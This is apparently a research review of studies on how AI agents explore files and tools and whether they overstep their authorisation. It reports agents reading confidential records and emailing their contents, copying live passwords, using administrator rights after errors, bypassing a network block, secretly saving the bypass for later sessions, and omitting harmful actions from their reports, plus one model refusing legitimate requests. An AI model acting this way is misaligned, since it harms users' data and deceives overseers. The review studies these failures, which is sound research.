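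Prompts had a smaller effect. With a basic prompt on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the planted answer in 23 percent of runs. The rate was 29 percent when the prompt told it to explore first, 30 percent when the prompt also said "be curious", and 37 percent when the prompt told it to investigate every file it discovered. This last prompt also gave the best results on the original benchmark without planted answers, raising success from 40.0 to 44.5 percent. Engländer and colleagues used it for their main Terminal-Bench results, so the agents that ignored answers there had been told to investigate every file.

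Making the answer more obvious didn't lead agents to use it more often. On SWE-bench Verified, agents used a file whose name ended in "READ_THIS_FIRST" in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 8.4 percent for a plainer name. When the answer on Terminal-Bench was encrypted, with instructions for decrypting it in another file, use fell to 20 percent and success fell to 37.9 percent, lower than with no answer. Perhaps some agents spent effort on decryption that they needed for the task. In the prey choice model, such an answer would be food that takes too long to handle.

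Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool as well as the shell reduced their use of planted answers in every comparison. The Command A agent in this table had been trained to fix bugs.

| Agent and harness | Used the answer, shell only | Used the answer, with editor | Success, shell only | Success, with editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 17.4% | 11.3% | 46.9% | 50.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 16.0% | 8.4% | 12.0% | 48.6% |
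| Command A, Terminus | 21.5% | 19.0% | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| Command A, SWE-agent | 11.1% | 5.4% | 25.2% | 35.2% |

Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with an editor start using it out of habit instead of examining their surroundings. Their claim that the settings that make agents most curious also give the best performance on the original benchmarks holds for the prompts but not for the editor, which reduced the use of answers and raised success, including on the original benchmark. For ordinary bugs, a good editing tool seems to help more than attention to unexpected files.

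The effect of training depended on the tasks it covered. Engländer and colleagues trained one version of Command A on varied terminal tasks and another only on AppWorld tasks, using about 20,000 turns for each. When they tested both on AppWorld with planted answers, the narrowly trained model solved more tasks on a single attempt (44 percent against 35) but used the planted answer less often (3.7 percent of runs against 6.3). Given ten attempts, it solved slightly fewer tasks than the broadly trained model (about 66 percent against 69), probably because its attempts were more alike.

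On Terminal-Bench the narrowly trained model also used fewer answers, 41 percent against 50, but it found fewer too, and both models used about 63 percent of the answers they found. Narrow training therefore seems to have made the model ignore answers it found on AppWorld but search less thoroughly on Terminal-Bench. Specialised training does not always reduce use. On SWE-bench Verified, the version trained on bug fixing used more answers than the version trained on terminal tasks, 21.5 percent against 14.8.

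Engländer and colleagues suggest this happens because models learn from successful trajectories in which every result fits the plan, so they learn to fetch what they expect and get little practice in changing course. They tried three ways of training models to notice more, such as removing files partway through a task and later restoring them, but none increased the use of answers.

### Could ignoring the answer be restraint?

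An agent that ignores a file called "solution" may be behaving properly, because developers don't want agents to cheat on tests and a complete answer in the working folder looks like a leak or a trap. On this view, a low score for using answers would be a sign of good training.

Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the reasoning of agents that found an answer and didn't use it. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 4.9 percent of cases. In 50 to 99.6 percent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, the reasoning never mentioned the answer. When the researchers prompted gpt-oss-120b, just after it found the file containing the answer, to reflect on whether anything it had seen was relevant, its use of the answer rose from 37 to 53 percent.

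This evidence has gaps. A model can avoid something without writing down why, especially if training has made the avoidance habitual, and the classifier read only the three turns after each sighting. The prompt to reflect could also have worked as permission to use the file.

Another of their tests, in which they named the file "README.md", is stronger evidence against restraint as the explanation. Agents saw the file in 82 percent of runs but opened or otherwise referred to it in only 37.5 percent, almost exactly the rate for "solution.sh". An agent that never opened the README couldn't have known that it held an answer, so the agent can't have been declining to cheat. Restraint could still explain part of the AppWorld result, where the help text stated what the command returned.

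Even if the agents simply failed to notice the answers, using those answers would not always have been right. Reading a file in the working folder is normally within a task's scope, but running an unknown script is riskier. Training an agent to act on every useful thing it finds could also make it more likely to use a stray password. Engländer and colleagues tested only answers placed where the agent was meant to work, so their results don't show whether an agent that overlooks a README would also overlook a credential.

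### How a search tool widens what agents read

The way a harness presents its tools also affects which files agents open. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) compared six sets of tools with similar capabilities. Three models each attempted 65 bugs ten times with each set, producing 11,700 trajectories. One set added a search tool that accepted questions in ordinary language. A second copy of the same model ran the usual shell searches and returned pieces of code, so the tool could reach only what the agent could already reach through the shell.

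Xu and colleagues measured how much the files read differed between repeated attempts at the same bug. If R₁ and R₂ are the sets of files read in two attempts, the distance between them is

1 − (files in both R₁ and R₂) / (files in either).

If one attempt reads files A, B and C and another reads B, C and D, the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The distance measures how much the attempts differ rather than how many files they read, so an agent that read every file each time would score zero. The ordinary-language search was the only set that raised the score for all three models, apparently because agents varied the wording of their early searches more.

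The search tool also increased agents' access to relevant files by more than 11 percent, but a smaller share of what they read was relevant. For example, suppose a bug has five relevant files. An agent using the shell reads six files, three of them relevant, while an agent using the search tool reads ten, four of them relevant. The search tool raises the share of relevant files the agent finds from 60 to 80 percent, but lowers the share of its reading that is relevant from 50 to 40 percent. The extra files do little harm in a code project, but in a company's shared drive they could include other people's documents.

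The wider reading rarely changed the outcome. Agents fixed about as many bugs with each set of tools, and their final code changes were similar even when they had read different files. The wider reading fits the marginal value theorem's prediction that easier travel leads to broader search. But Xu and colleagues didn't test the theorem, because they didn't measure how long agents stayed with each source.

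With another set of tools, agents wrote Python programs instead of shell commands. They succeeded about as often in 41.6 percent fewer steps, because one program could search files, edit them and run checks. A limit on steps would therefore restrict these agents less than agents using a shell.

### Exploring before there is a task

Agents can also explore an environment in advance, without being told what they will need. Samuel and colleagues had AI systems study six kinds of environment and leave notes, indexes or scripts for another agent, which then attempted tasks the first system had never seen. They expected that studying more files and tools might improve preparation, but found no consistent relationship.

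Corpus2Skill uses a fixed procedure to summarise documents and sort them into a hierarchy. On a collection of 697 US Treasury bulletins, it processed every file, yet the second agent scored 0.535 with its help and 0.549 with no preparation. An agent that chose what to study read fewer files and raised the score to 0.633. But on a collection of about 100,000 documents, Corpus2Skill was by far the best method, raising the score from 0.197 to 0.471. An index of everything seems to help more when a collection is too large to search efficiently without one.

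In a simulated law firm's files, finding a special tool may have mattered more than the number of files explored. The tool could read documents in formats that ordinary text commands can't. Methods that found and used it led to scores of 0.35 to 0.38, while those that didn't led to scores of 0.22 to 0.31. The methods differed in other ways too, so the tool may not account for the whole gap.

Spending more on exploration didn't reliably help either. Samuel and colleagues raised the study budget from $1 to $50 in three of the environments, and scores rose steadily only in the law firm, and only for the two systems that chose their own approach. A larger budget may just lead an agent to do more of what it was already doing.

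Good preparation saved later effort. An agent without notes needed two to eight attempts, scored by its best one, to match the best score from a single attempt with notes. But incomplete notes could be worse than none. In a consulting task, such notes led the second agent to general pricing documents and away from the two files with the figures it needed.

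## Do agents that gather more also cause more side effects?

An agent that makes more tool calls has more chances to overstep, even if it takes just as much care over each one. Suppose every call carries the same small risk p of being an out-of-scope action. The chance of at least one such action in a run of n calls is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each call has a 1 percent chance of taking an out-of-scope action, a run of 10 calls has a 9.6 percent chance of including at least one, and a run of 40 calls has a 33 percent chance. The longer runs would overstep more than three times as often, even though the risk per call is the same.

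The formula can also be turned round to estimate the risk per call:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

If one agent oversteps in 20 percent of its 10-call runs and another in 33 percent of its 40-call runs, their risks per call are 2.2 and 1.0 percent. The second agent is less likely to overstep on any given call but oversteps in more of its runs. A company choosing between them needs the rate per run, because that is how often a delegated task will go wrong. A researcher who wants to know whether gathering more makes an agent behave worse needs the risk per call.

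Real runs depart from the constant-risk baseline. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) gave a simulated attacker up to four turns, and then up to ten, to push agents into unsafe behaviour in the same 180 scenarios. Across 14 of the 16 kinds of risk tested, the unsafe rate rose from 30.9 to 35.5 percent. A constant risk per turn would have raised it to about 60 percent, assuming every conversation used all its turns. Most failures therefore seem to have come early. The test varied conversation length but not the number of things the agent touched.

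*SafetyDrift* (2026) models a run as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Each state combines the data the agent has been exposed to, the power of the tools it has used and how reversible its actions are. Every agent in the experiments eventually reached a violation if left unsupervised, but any constant risk per call would lead to one in a long enough run. At 1 percent per call, a run of 459 calls has a 99 percent chance of containing an out-of-scope action. Some types of task had a sharp point of no return and others had none, which is more informative because a constant risk can't explain the difference.

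Whether an agent crosses a boundary depends heavily on the task. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 crossed a boundary in 57 percent of runs. Each task was run four times, so if crossings had been equally likely on every task, 97 percent of tasks would have had at least one. Only 66 percent did, which means that some tasks led to crossings in nearly every run and others in none.

A fair test therefore has to compare runs where the agent gathers a lot with runs where it gathers little, on the same task. It also has to account for capability, because a weak agent may fail before it reaches anything it could damage.

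### Capable models cross more boundaries

Cao and colleagues' Authorization Drift Benchmark has 648 tasks in seven domains. Each task is meant to be achievable using only authorised actions, but also to offer several tempting, unauthorised extra actions, usually six. Testing 13 models produced 25,207 trajectories. A language model judged whether the agent had completed the task.

Six models completed at least 90 percent of tasks, and they crossed a boundary in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Models that completed fewer tasks also crossed fewer boundaries. The table gives four examples, with the share of runs with each type of violation. Scope violations here mean going beyond the requested objective, and time violations mean saving state or scheduling follow-ups for a one-off task.

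| Model | Tasks completed | Any violation | Data | Scope | Time | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 45.2% | 12.8% | 15.3% | 14.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 70.7% | 38.9% | 30.2% | 6.4% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 6.0% | 6.6% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Across the 13 models, the correlation between completing tasks and crossing boundaries was 0.86. Still, most tasks could be completed without crossing a boundary. When eight of the models attempted each task up to four times, at least one run did so on 86 percent of tasks.

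The task design may partly explain the correlation. Each temptation, such as a field showing that nobody has saved the summary, appears in the result of a call the agent needs to make, so a model that rarely makes those calls rarely sees the temptations. Llama 4 Maverick's low rate is therefore weak evidence of restraint, particularly since it completed the task in only about a quarter of the runs where it stayed within the boundary.

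Cao and colleagues also fitted a regression to individual runs, which comes closest to testing whether gathering more leads to more violations. After they adjusted for model family and domain, the odds of a violation were almost the same in completed and failed runs (odds ratio 1.02, where 1 means no difference). So the strong correlation across models seems to come largely from differences between families, such as the Llama models' low rates of both completion and violation.

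When the regression also included the number of tool calls, the odds ratio rose to 1.22, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. Cao and colleagues don't report the coefficient for the number of calls, which would show whether longer runs contained more violations, but not whether broader exploration did. They also warn that the number of calls may be a mediator. A capable model might overstep *because* it makes more calls, and adjusting for calls would then remove part of the effect the regression is meant to measure.

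### Early over-reading and later overreach

Data violations (unauthorised reading) were the most common type for the stronger models. They also tended to come first, peaking between 20 and 50 percent of the way through a run. Scope and time violations peaked between 60 and 80 percent, and tool violations after 70 percent. This order could mean that unauthorised reading leads to other violations later, or it could just reflect that agents tend to collect information before they act on it.

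If over-reading led to overreach, the same runs should tend to contain both. The correlations between data violations and the other three types were only 0.11 to 0.15. Scope and time violations correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.30.

Even with a correlation this low, the risk of a scope violation can be much higher in runs with a data violation, because most runs contain no scope violation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 commits data violations in 45.2 percent of runs and scope violations in 12.8 percent. If the correlation between the two were 0.13, scope violations would occur in about 18 percent of the runs with a data violation and 9 percent of the runs without one. A monitor that stopped every run with a data violation to prevent scope violations would therefore raise a false alarm about 82 percent of the time, although it would also stop the data violations.

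The doubling may not be real either, because the correlations pool runs from all the models. An equal mix of runs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick would have a correlation of about 0.12 even if data and scope violations were unrelated within each model, because Claude has high rates of both and Llama has low rates of both. The full set of 13 models is less extreme, but differences between tasks could add to the effect. Correlations calculated separately for each model and task would be much more informative.

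In some runs, over-reading clearly contributed to a later violation. The agent that read confidential board minutes while summarising a quarterly report then added next quarter's budget plans from the minutes to the summary and emailed it. Another agent given the same task read only the report and sent an equally complete summary.

These correlations concern unauthorised reading, not how widely an agent explores. Opening one forbidden record counts as a data violation, but reading fifty authorised files does not. The correlations don't show whether reading widely within the authorised scope predicts side effects.

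### When fewer violations mean less work done

Cao and colleagues also tested four models in two harnesses with more structure. ReAct has the model write out its reasoning before each action, and a planner-executor has one component write a plan and another carry it out. The last three columns below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Crossed a boundary: plain | ReAct | Planner-executor | Finished cleanly: plain | ReAct | Planner-executor |
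|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 61% | 30% | 8% | 37% | 46% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43% | 33% | 26% | 53% | 44% | 31% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 39% | 36% | 7% | 43% | 37% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 7% | 21% | 34% | 29% | 19% |

The planner-executor reduced violations for three of the four models, but mainly by making them less competent. Qwen3.6-35B's task completion fell from 93 percent to 24 percent, and all four models finished fewer tasks cleanly. An agent that does very little has few chances to cause damage, so a developer who looked only at violations would have chosen the worst harness for most of these models.

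Cao and colleagues conclude that the heavier harnesses did not both improve safety and preserve clean completion. In the table, however, ReAct halved Qwen3.6-35B's violations and raised its share of clean finishes from 37 to 46 percent, even though the model completed fewer tasks overall. This is only one model out of four, but it suggests that a harness can reduce overreach by more than it reduces useful work.

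The violation rates would be misleading as estimates for ordinary use, and Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test. The automatic check accepted a task only if an agent crossed a boundary in at least two of eight trial runs. A language model revised the rejected tasks, with instructions to strengthen temptations that agents had ignored. If a request gave an agent no reason to look for more context, the model could add a vague requirement, such as a tone suited to the relationship with the recipient. About half the tasks still failed the check after revision and went to human reviewers.

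This procedure favours tasks on which agents over-read, which may partly explain why data violations are so common. Half of the trial runs used Qwen3.6-35B, which later had the highest violation rate, so the selection may have raised its rate in particular. A human auditor also checked 20 of the finished tasks and judged the authorised route fully workable in only 14.

### Ordinary pressure and long exploration

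Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. They defined each task by an authorization contract and ran it with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, which gave 6,864 trajectories. Agents went out of scope in 19.2 percent of them, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations.

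Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall, with 19.3 percent of runs out of scope at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. But higher effort lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 17.0 to 13.9 percent and raised it for Claude Sonnet 5 from 16.2 to 19.6 percent, so developers can't assume that more reasoning will keep a model in scope.

Agents went out of scope more often when a task contained an everyday difficulty (23.5 percent of runs) than when it contained a malicious instruction planted in something the agent would read (17.6 percent). The comparison used 87 pairs of tasks, matched so that one version had the difficulty and the other had the planted instruction. The difficulties included vague requests, authorised routes that took more steps than an unauthorised shortcut, and urgent-looking items next to the material the task covered. One plausible reason for the result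 is that developers have trained models to resist planted instructions but have given less attention to everyday difficulties. If so, reading widely could be risky even without attackers, because each new folder may hold an item that seems to need attention.

Across Zhang and colleagues' 24 combinations, the correlation between completing tasks and going out of scope was zero, whereas Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86. The two results are compatible because all but one of Zhang and colleagues' combinations completed between 82 and 97 percent of tasks, while Cao and colleagues' models ranged from 27 to 93 percent. Capability may matter mainly up to the point where an agent can do the work at all. Beyond that, agents with nearly equal completion rates still differ widely in how often they go out of scope.

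Gemini 3.8 Flash may be a counterexample to the idea that agents that explore longer overreach more. At high effort in the OpenHands harness, it reached the 35-step limit in 43 percent of runs, often because it kept exploring when it should have finished. In one run, the user asked it to find a target figure in its workspace. It listed running processes, searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and continued until it ran out of steps. Yet it went out of scope in only 16.8 percent of its high-effort runs, below the average for all agents and below its own 19.9 percent at low effort.

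The lower rate came from the runs the agent failed to finish. Among completed runs, it went out of scope about equally often at high effort (19.5 percent) and low effort (19.0 percent). An agent that runs out of steps while still exploring stops before it sends or deletes anything, so a higher step limit might have raised the rate. The judge also looked only for actions listed in advance, so it could have missed other unauthorised reads during exploration.

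Some ways of gathering information were associated with less overreach. Agents that asked the user something before completing the task went out of scope in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and domain. It doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach, since more cautious agents may also ask more. In 313 runs, agents both asked a question and went out of scope, and in 214 of those they asked only after the first out-of-scope action. Asking that late may let the user limit the damage, but it can't have prevented the first violation.

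### The same models in different harnesses

Coding agents overstep at a similar average rate, but with much larger differences between harnesses. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding harnesses with five models each, running each combination 500 times on harmless requests. Agents were overeager in 19.5 percent of runs. In one scenario, the user asked only to migrate a database to a new structure. Agents opened a hidden configuration file and copied the live database password into the migration script, when they could have referred to it by its variable name.

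The share of overeager runs ranged from 4.8 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI to 57.2 percent for GLM-5 in OpenHands. In Claude Code, GLM-5 was overeager in only 8.0 percent of runs. The harness accounted for 56 percent of the variation that the statistical analysis explained, the model for 21 percent, and particular pairings of the two for 23 percent.

OpenHands had the highest average, 36 percent, compared with 11 to 16 percent for the other three harnesses. In AuthorizationBench, however, it had the lowest average of the three harnesses, 18.1 percent, so it doesn't make agents overstep more in every setting. Harnesses differ in their tools, built-in prompts and how they manage context, and neither study varied these one at a time, so the results can't show whether giving an agent more tools leads to more side effects.

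SNARE's 19.5 percent also isn't an estimate of how often agents overstep in normal use. The system uses a bandit algorithm to spend part of each agent's runs on the kinds of scenario that have triggered the most overeager behaviour so far. It also adds small pressures to the prompt or the files. Qu and colleagues could compare 12 pairings with the earlier *Overeager Coding Agents*. The rate for these was 22 percent in the new test and 10 percent in the old one, although some model versions had also changed. The new scoring rule also counts any net addition or deletion of files, including changes that a user might have welcomed.

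### Overreach without any searching

Agents can cause side effects even when they have nothing to search for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, with the whole starting state in the prompt. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2 percent contained an unauthorised change, such as cancelling a series of meetings when the user had asked to cancel one. Rates ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though the two completed similar shares of the tasks (86 and 91 percent). Differences in how widely the agents searched can't explain much of this spread, because the prompt already contained the relevant information and the scoring ignored reads.

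Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the relevant records were linked to others, in a thread or across several tools. This might mean that agents do more damage when they can reach more records, but some of the requests were ambiguous, such as one to forward Alice's email when two of her emails matched. The rate for clear requests can be calculated separately from the published rates.

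| How the records are connected | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly isolated | 11% | 9% |
| Reachable by outsiders | 17% | 9% |
| Linked in a thread, series or hierarchy | 76% | 9% |
| Linked across several tools | 62% | 7% |

Linked records made no difference when requests were clear. The whole increase came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have followed its instructions and asked which record the user meant. Access to more items seems dangerous mainly when the agent doesn't know which one the request concerns. Each row of the table covers only 8 to 13 ambiguous tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is very large.

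### Wide readers that change little

Reading more can also go with changing less. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 11 models on 100 pairs of business tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request, but the company's records authorised it in only one of them. For example, a user asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy allows the agent to make the payment, or even view the recipient's bank details, only if someone has verified the recipient. A careful agent reads the policy and the verification record before doing either.

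The table compares six of the models. The middle two columns cover the unauthorised versions and separate runs where the only violation was reading a protected record from runs with a harmful change or disclosure.

| Model | Runs with broad listing queries | Unauthorised reading only | Harmful change or disclosure | Authorised work completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 77.0% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
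| Gemini 4 Carbon | 71.2% | 34.7% | 0.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 29.5% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.8% | 34.0% | 1.5% | 59.0% |
| GPT 6 Luna | 8.8% | 24.7% | 16.7% | 44.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 8.7% | 26.0% | 35.9% | 63.1% |

The two Gemini models searched most broadly and made no harmful changes, while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro rarely searched broadly and caused the most harm. Whenever the Gemini models read a protected record too early, they then refused the prohibited action. Wide reading probably helped them refuse by leading them to the evidence that the request was unauthorised. In the unauthorised versions, Gemini 4 Neon found the deciding record in 99 percent of runs and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro in 48 percent.

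In the published figures for all 11 models, broad listing queries correlate at about −0.5 with harmful changes and about +0.2 with unauthorised reading. With so few models, either correlation could be due to chance, but together they give a reason to doubt that agents that gather more will generally cause more side effects.

Breadth doesn't explain the unauthorised reading very well either. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely used broad queries, but it read protected records about as often as the Gemini models did. These models read in a similar order, each requesting a protected record before or together with the policy in about 46 percent of runs. GPT 6.2 Astra did this in 13.5 percent of runs and had far fewer unauthorised reads, but it also refused or delayed nearly a third of legitimate requests.

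Premature reads made up 78 percent of all violations in the unauthorised versions. That share depends on the mix of tasks, since 42 of the 100 restrict what an agent may read. Zhao and Lin also chose some of the tasks after seeing how models performed on them, so the differences between models are more useful for describing how they fail than for ranking them. Whether Gemini's pattern is better than Doubao's depends on what the records contain, because a mistaken payment may be recoverable but nobody can undo reading a confidential medical file.

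### An experiment that could settle it

No published study appears to have regressed side effects on the number of distinct things an agent touched, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports both unnecessary calls and unintended changes for a small model on 498 simulated tasks. When the model could chain several calls into one program, it made 0.24 unnecessary calls per task and changed something outside the goal on 10.2 percent of tasks. When it worked one step at a time, it made half as many unnecessary calls but changed something outside the goal on slightly more tasks, 12.2 percent. Further training brought both measures to zero, but these results don't show that either causes the other.

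A regression on existing trajectories would be a cheap start. For each call t, it could estimate

log-odds of an out-of-scope change = task + model + β × log(1 + b) + γ × t,

where b is the number of distinct things the agent has touched before that call. The terms for task and model absorb their average differences, and γ captures any change in risk as a run gets longer. An agent that re-reads a file raises t but not b, so the two can be told apart. If β is zero, wide readers may still overstep in more runs, but only because they make more calls. A positive β would mean that calls become riskier after wide reading, and a negative β would fit the idea that reading helps an agent avoid mistakes.

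Even this would not establish causation, because an agent may read more when it is already struggling. Researchers would need to vary breadth themselves, as Li and colleagues did by spreading the same information over more files. For example, one version of a task could put the information in three long files that take four calls each to read, and another in 12 short files that take one call each. Both versions would need 12 reading calls, but the second would involve four times as many files. All the files would have to be within the scope, so that reading them would not itself count as a violation.

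The experiment should also vary the number of temptations independently of the number of files, for instance by placing either one or four stray passwords among the required files. If side effects rose with the number of passwords but not with the number of files, the danger would come from what agents find, and a developer could reduce it by removing credentials from shared folders. If side effects rose with the number of files alone, limiting breadth would be worthwhile even in an environment without stray passwords.

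Such an experiment would need about 700 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent in the share of runs with an out-of-scope change. That figure assumes independent runs, but violations cluster strongly by task, so the real number would be higher. It would be better to spread the runs over many tasks than to repeat a few, and to choose the tasks without first checking that agents overstep on them.

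## Does exploring after an error or obstacle lead to harm?

Ordinary errors also change how far an agent explores. If a file is missing, for example, the agent has to look elsewhere or give up. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple, harmless requests and made something fail each time. They define an accidental meltdown as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to such an error, when nobody has attacked the agent or asked it to do anything wrong.

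The main experiment used eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20, in four harnesses. The harnesses included OpenAI's coding harness Codex and Magentic-One, in which several specialised agents share a task. A smaller pilot ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Of the 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9 percent) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. The table gives the rate for each type of error, excluding the pilot.

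| What went wrong | What the user wanted | Runs with a meltdown |
|---|---|---|
| The website answered "too many requests" | An analysis of data on a web page | 91.7% |
| Only an administrator could read the file, and administrator rights were within the agent's reach | One value from the file | 89.4% |
| The file did not exist | A short summary of it | 80.6% |
| The agent lacked permission to read the file | Its main point or first lines | 80.0% |
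| The web page did not exist | An analysis of its data | 69.5% |
| Only part of the web page arrived | Two points from it | 14.4% |
| A script needed software that the computer lacked | Whether one step of the script had run | 10.6% |

Jha and colleagues sorted the behaviours into 13 categories, including searching broadly through files or websites, reading unrelated private files, using administrator rights, evading a site's limits, contacting strangers and making false claims about the result. The count includes actions that an agent only planned, or tried without success, so it is higher than the rate of actual damage. When GPT-5 attempted one of these actions, it succeeded 58 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the harness.

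A language model did the grading, and its labels matched those of human experts for 96.5 percent of 260 behaviours. Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded 150 of the runs that the first model had labelled as meltdowns and agreed on 82 percent of them. Even if Gemini had found no meltdowns in the other runs, its overall meltdown rate would still have been about 53 percent.

Agents left about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours out of their final reports to the user. Some of these were plans they never carried out, but agents also omitted 41 percent of the behaviours they did carry out. GPT-5 disclosed 74 percent of the behaviours it carried out and GPT-5.4 only 44 percent, so newer models were not more open.

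### What the error-free runs show

As a control, Jha and colleagues applied the same grading to 406 successful runs without errors. It flagged one behaviour of medium severity and two of low severity, or 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 66.8 in the runs with errors. Because the researchers introduced the errors, this is good evidence that errors cause the behaviour. The greater length of the runs with errors can't account for the difference, since at the control's rate even a 30-step run would have only about a 1.2 percent chance of containing a harmful step.

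The size of the gap is less informative because the control covers only runs that succeeded, and an agent can't evade a request limit it never encounters.

The evidence about exploration is weaker. Jha and colleagues measured exploration by dividing the number of steps in a run by the average number the same harness took on the same task without an error. If a task normally takes 6 steps, a run that hits an error and takes 15 scores 2.5. Errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs with a meltdown were longer than runs with an error but no meltdown. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled the labels on the runs to test the second difference, a gap that large appeared less than four times in 10,000.

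This is a correlation, and part of it comes from how the categories are defined. Two of the 13 categories, searching the local file system and probing websites, are themselves kinds of exploration, so an agent that searches broadly enough gets a medium rating for the search alone. The step count also doesn't measure breadth.

Some of the runs' extra length may also come after the harm. Jha and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended every run after a fixed number of steps.

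| Maximum steps | Meltdowns prevented | Successful error-free runs cut short |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.8% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 4.4% |

A limit of ten steps would have prevented only a fifth of the meltdowns, so most had begun by then. About 30 percent had begun within three steps. An agent that gets around an obstacle early still has to finish the task, which makes the run longer. A limit of 20 steps would also have cut short almost as large a share of the successful runs as of the meltdowns.

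Another possibility is that some errors take longer to deal with and also offer more ways to misbehave. The published breakdown by harness and error type allows a rough check. Nine combinations had runs both with and without a meltdown, and in eight of them the runs with a meltdown were longer on average. For example, in a coding harness called Claw Code, runs that hit a "too many requests" error were about six times the normal length with a meltdown and twice the normal length without one. The type of error therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

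Some meltdowns involved very little exploration. In Codex, runs with a meltdown were 94 percent shorter than normal when the page didn't exist and 61 percent shorter when the site refused requests. False claims are probably the reason, because an agent can say a dataset doesn't exist without looking for it, and Codex produced 94 of the 110 false claims in GPT-5's runs.

### When the expected source fails

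In the prey choice model, a forager starts to take poorer food when the best food becomes scarce. One of Jha and colleagues' runs closely resembles this. A user asked GPT-5, running in Magentic-One, to analyse the data at a web address, but the site kept returning a "too many requests" error. The agent reloaded the page, looked through the rest of the site and tried the Internet Archive, search engines and an outside service that fetches pages. It then opened the site owner's CV, found an email address and sent the owner a message asking for the file. It was still searching the owner's code repositories when it ran out of time. All of these sources were available at the start, but the agent would have had no reason to open the owner's CV if the file had loaded.

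The differences between error types fit this reading too. The two errors with the lowest rates were the only two of the seven that left the agent with something to give the user. When only part of a page arrived, the agent could summarise that part. When software was missing, the user mainly wanted to know whether a step in the script had run, so the agent could answer fully by reporting that it had failed. Jha and colleagues didn't design the errors to test this, and there are other explanations. For example, an agent can often install missing software legitimately.

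The model has no place for one option that every agent has, which is to tell the user that the source has failed. An animal gains nothing by reporting that it found no food. Suppose an agent values only finished tasks, and consider three sources with invented odds:

- The requested file has a 95 percent chance of finishing the task and takes one step, so it is worth 0.95 per step.
- An archived copy has a 10 percent chance and takes two steps, so it is worth 0.05 per step.
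- The owner's CV has a 2 percent chance and takes four steps, so it is worth 0.005 per step.

The agent ignores the last two sources while the file is available. Once the file fails, even the CV is better than stopping, because stopping is worth nothing. If an honest report of failure took one step and were worth 0.3 of a finished task, it would be better than both remaining sources, and the agent would stop at once. On this account, how far an agent widens its search depends as much on how much it values reporting failure as on how scarce good sources are.

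This may also help explain why the rate is much higher than in AuthorizationBench, where agents went out of scope in 23.5 percent of runs with an everyday difficulty. Those agents could finish most of their tasks, while most of the errors in the meltdown experiment made the requested item impossible to get. The meltdown experiment's categories also cover false claims and unsafe advice to the user.

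### Persistence or a wrong guess about permission

Two other explanations would fit many of the same runs. An agent might keep working until something succeeds, without comparing sources, or it might wrongly believe that the user would allow what it does.

In Jha and colleagues' pilot with Claude Opus 4.8, half of the 80 runs used a persistent mode, which pushes the agent to keep going until it reaches its goal. Those 40 runs contained 52 behaviours of medium or high severity, compared with 39 in the 40 normal runs. Searches through websites and local files rarely or never appeared in the normal runs. In a pilot this small, a difference of 13 behaviours could easily be due to chance.

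One of the pilot's runs is more informative than the totals. The agent was looking for a web page that didn't exist, worked out that its network was blocking the site, and stopped. The persistent mode then prompted it to continue. It bypassed the block and saved instructions for doing so in a memory that later sessions could read. It told the user about the bypass but not about the saved instructions. Scarcity was the same before and after the prompt, so it alone can't explain why the agent resumed.

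A better test of persistence would use a long task in which nothing fails, with the same private files and administrator rights within reach. If agents overstep merely because they keep going, they should do so about as often per step as in a failed run of the same length. If scarcity is responsible, they should rarely overstep until a source fails. The existing error-free runs can't distinguish these explanations because they were mostly short and lacked the obstacles that can prompt an agent to overstep.

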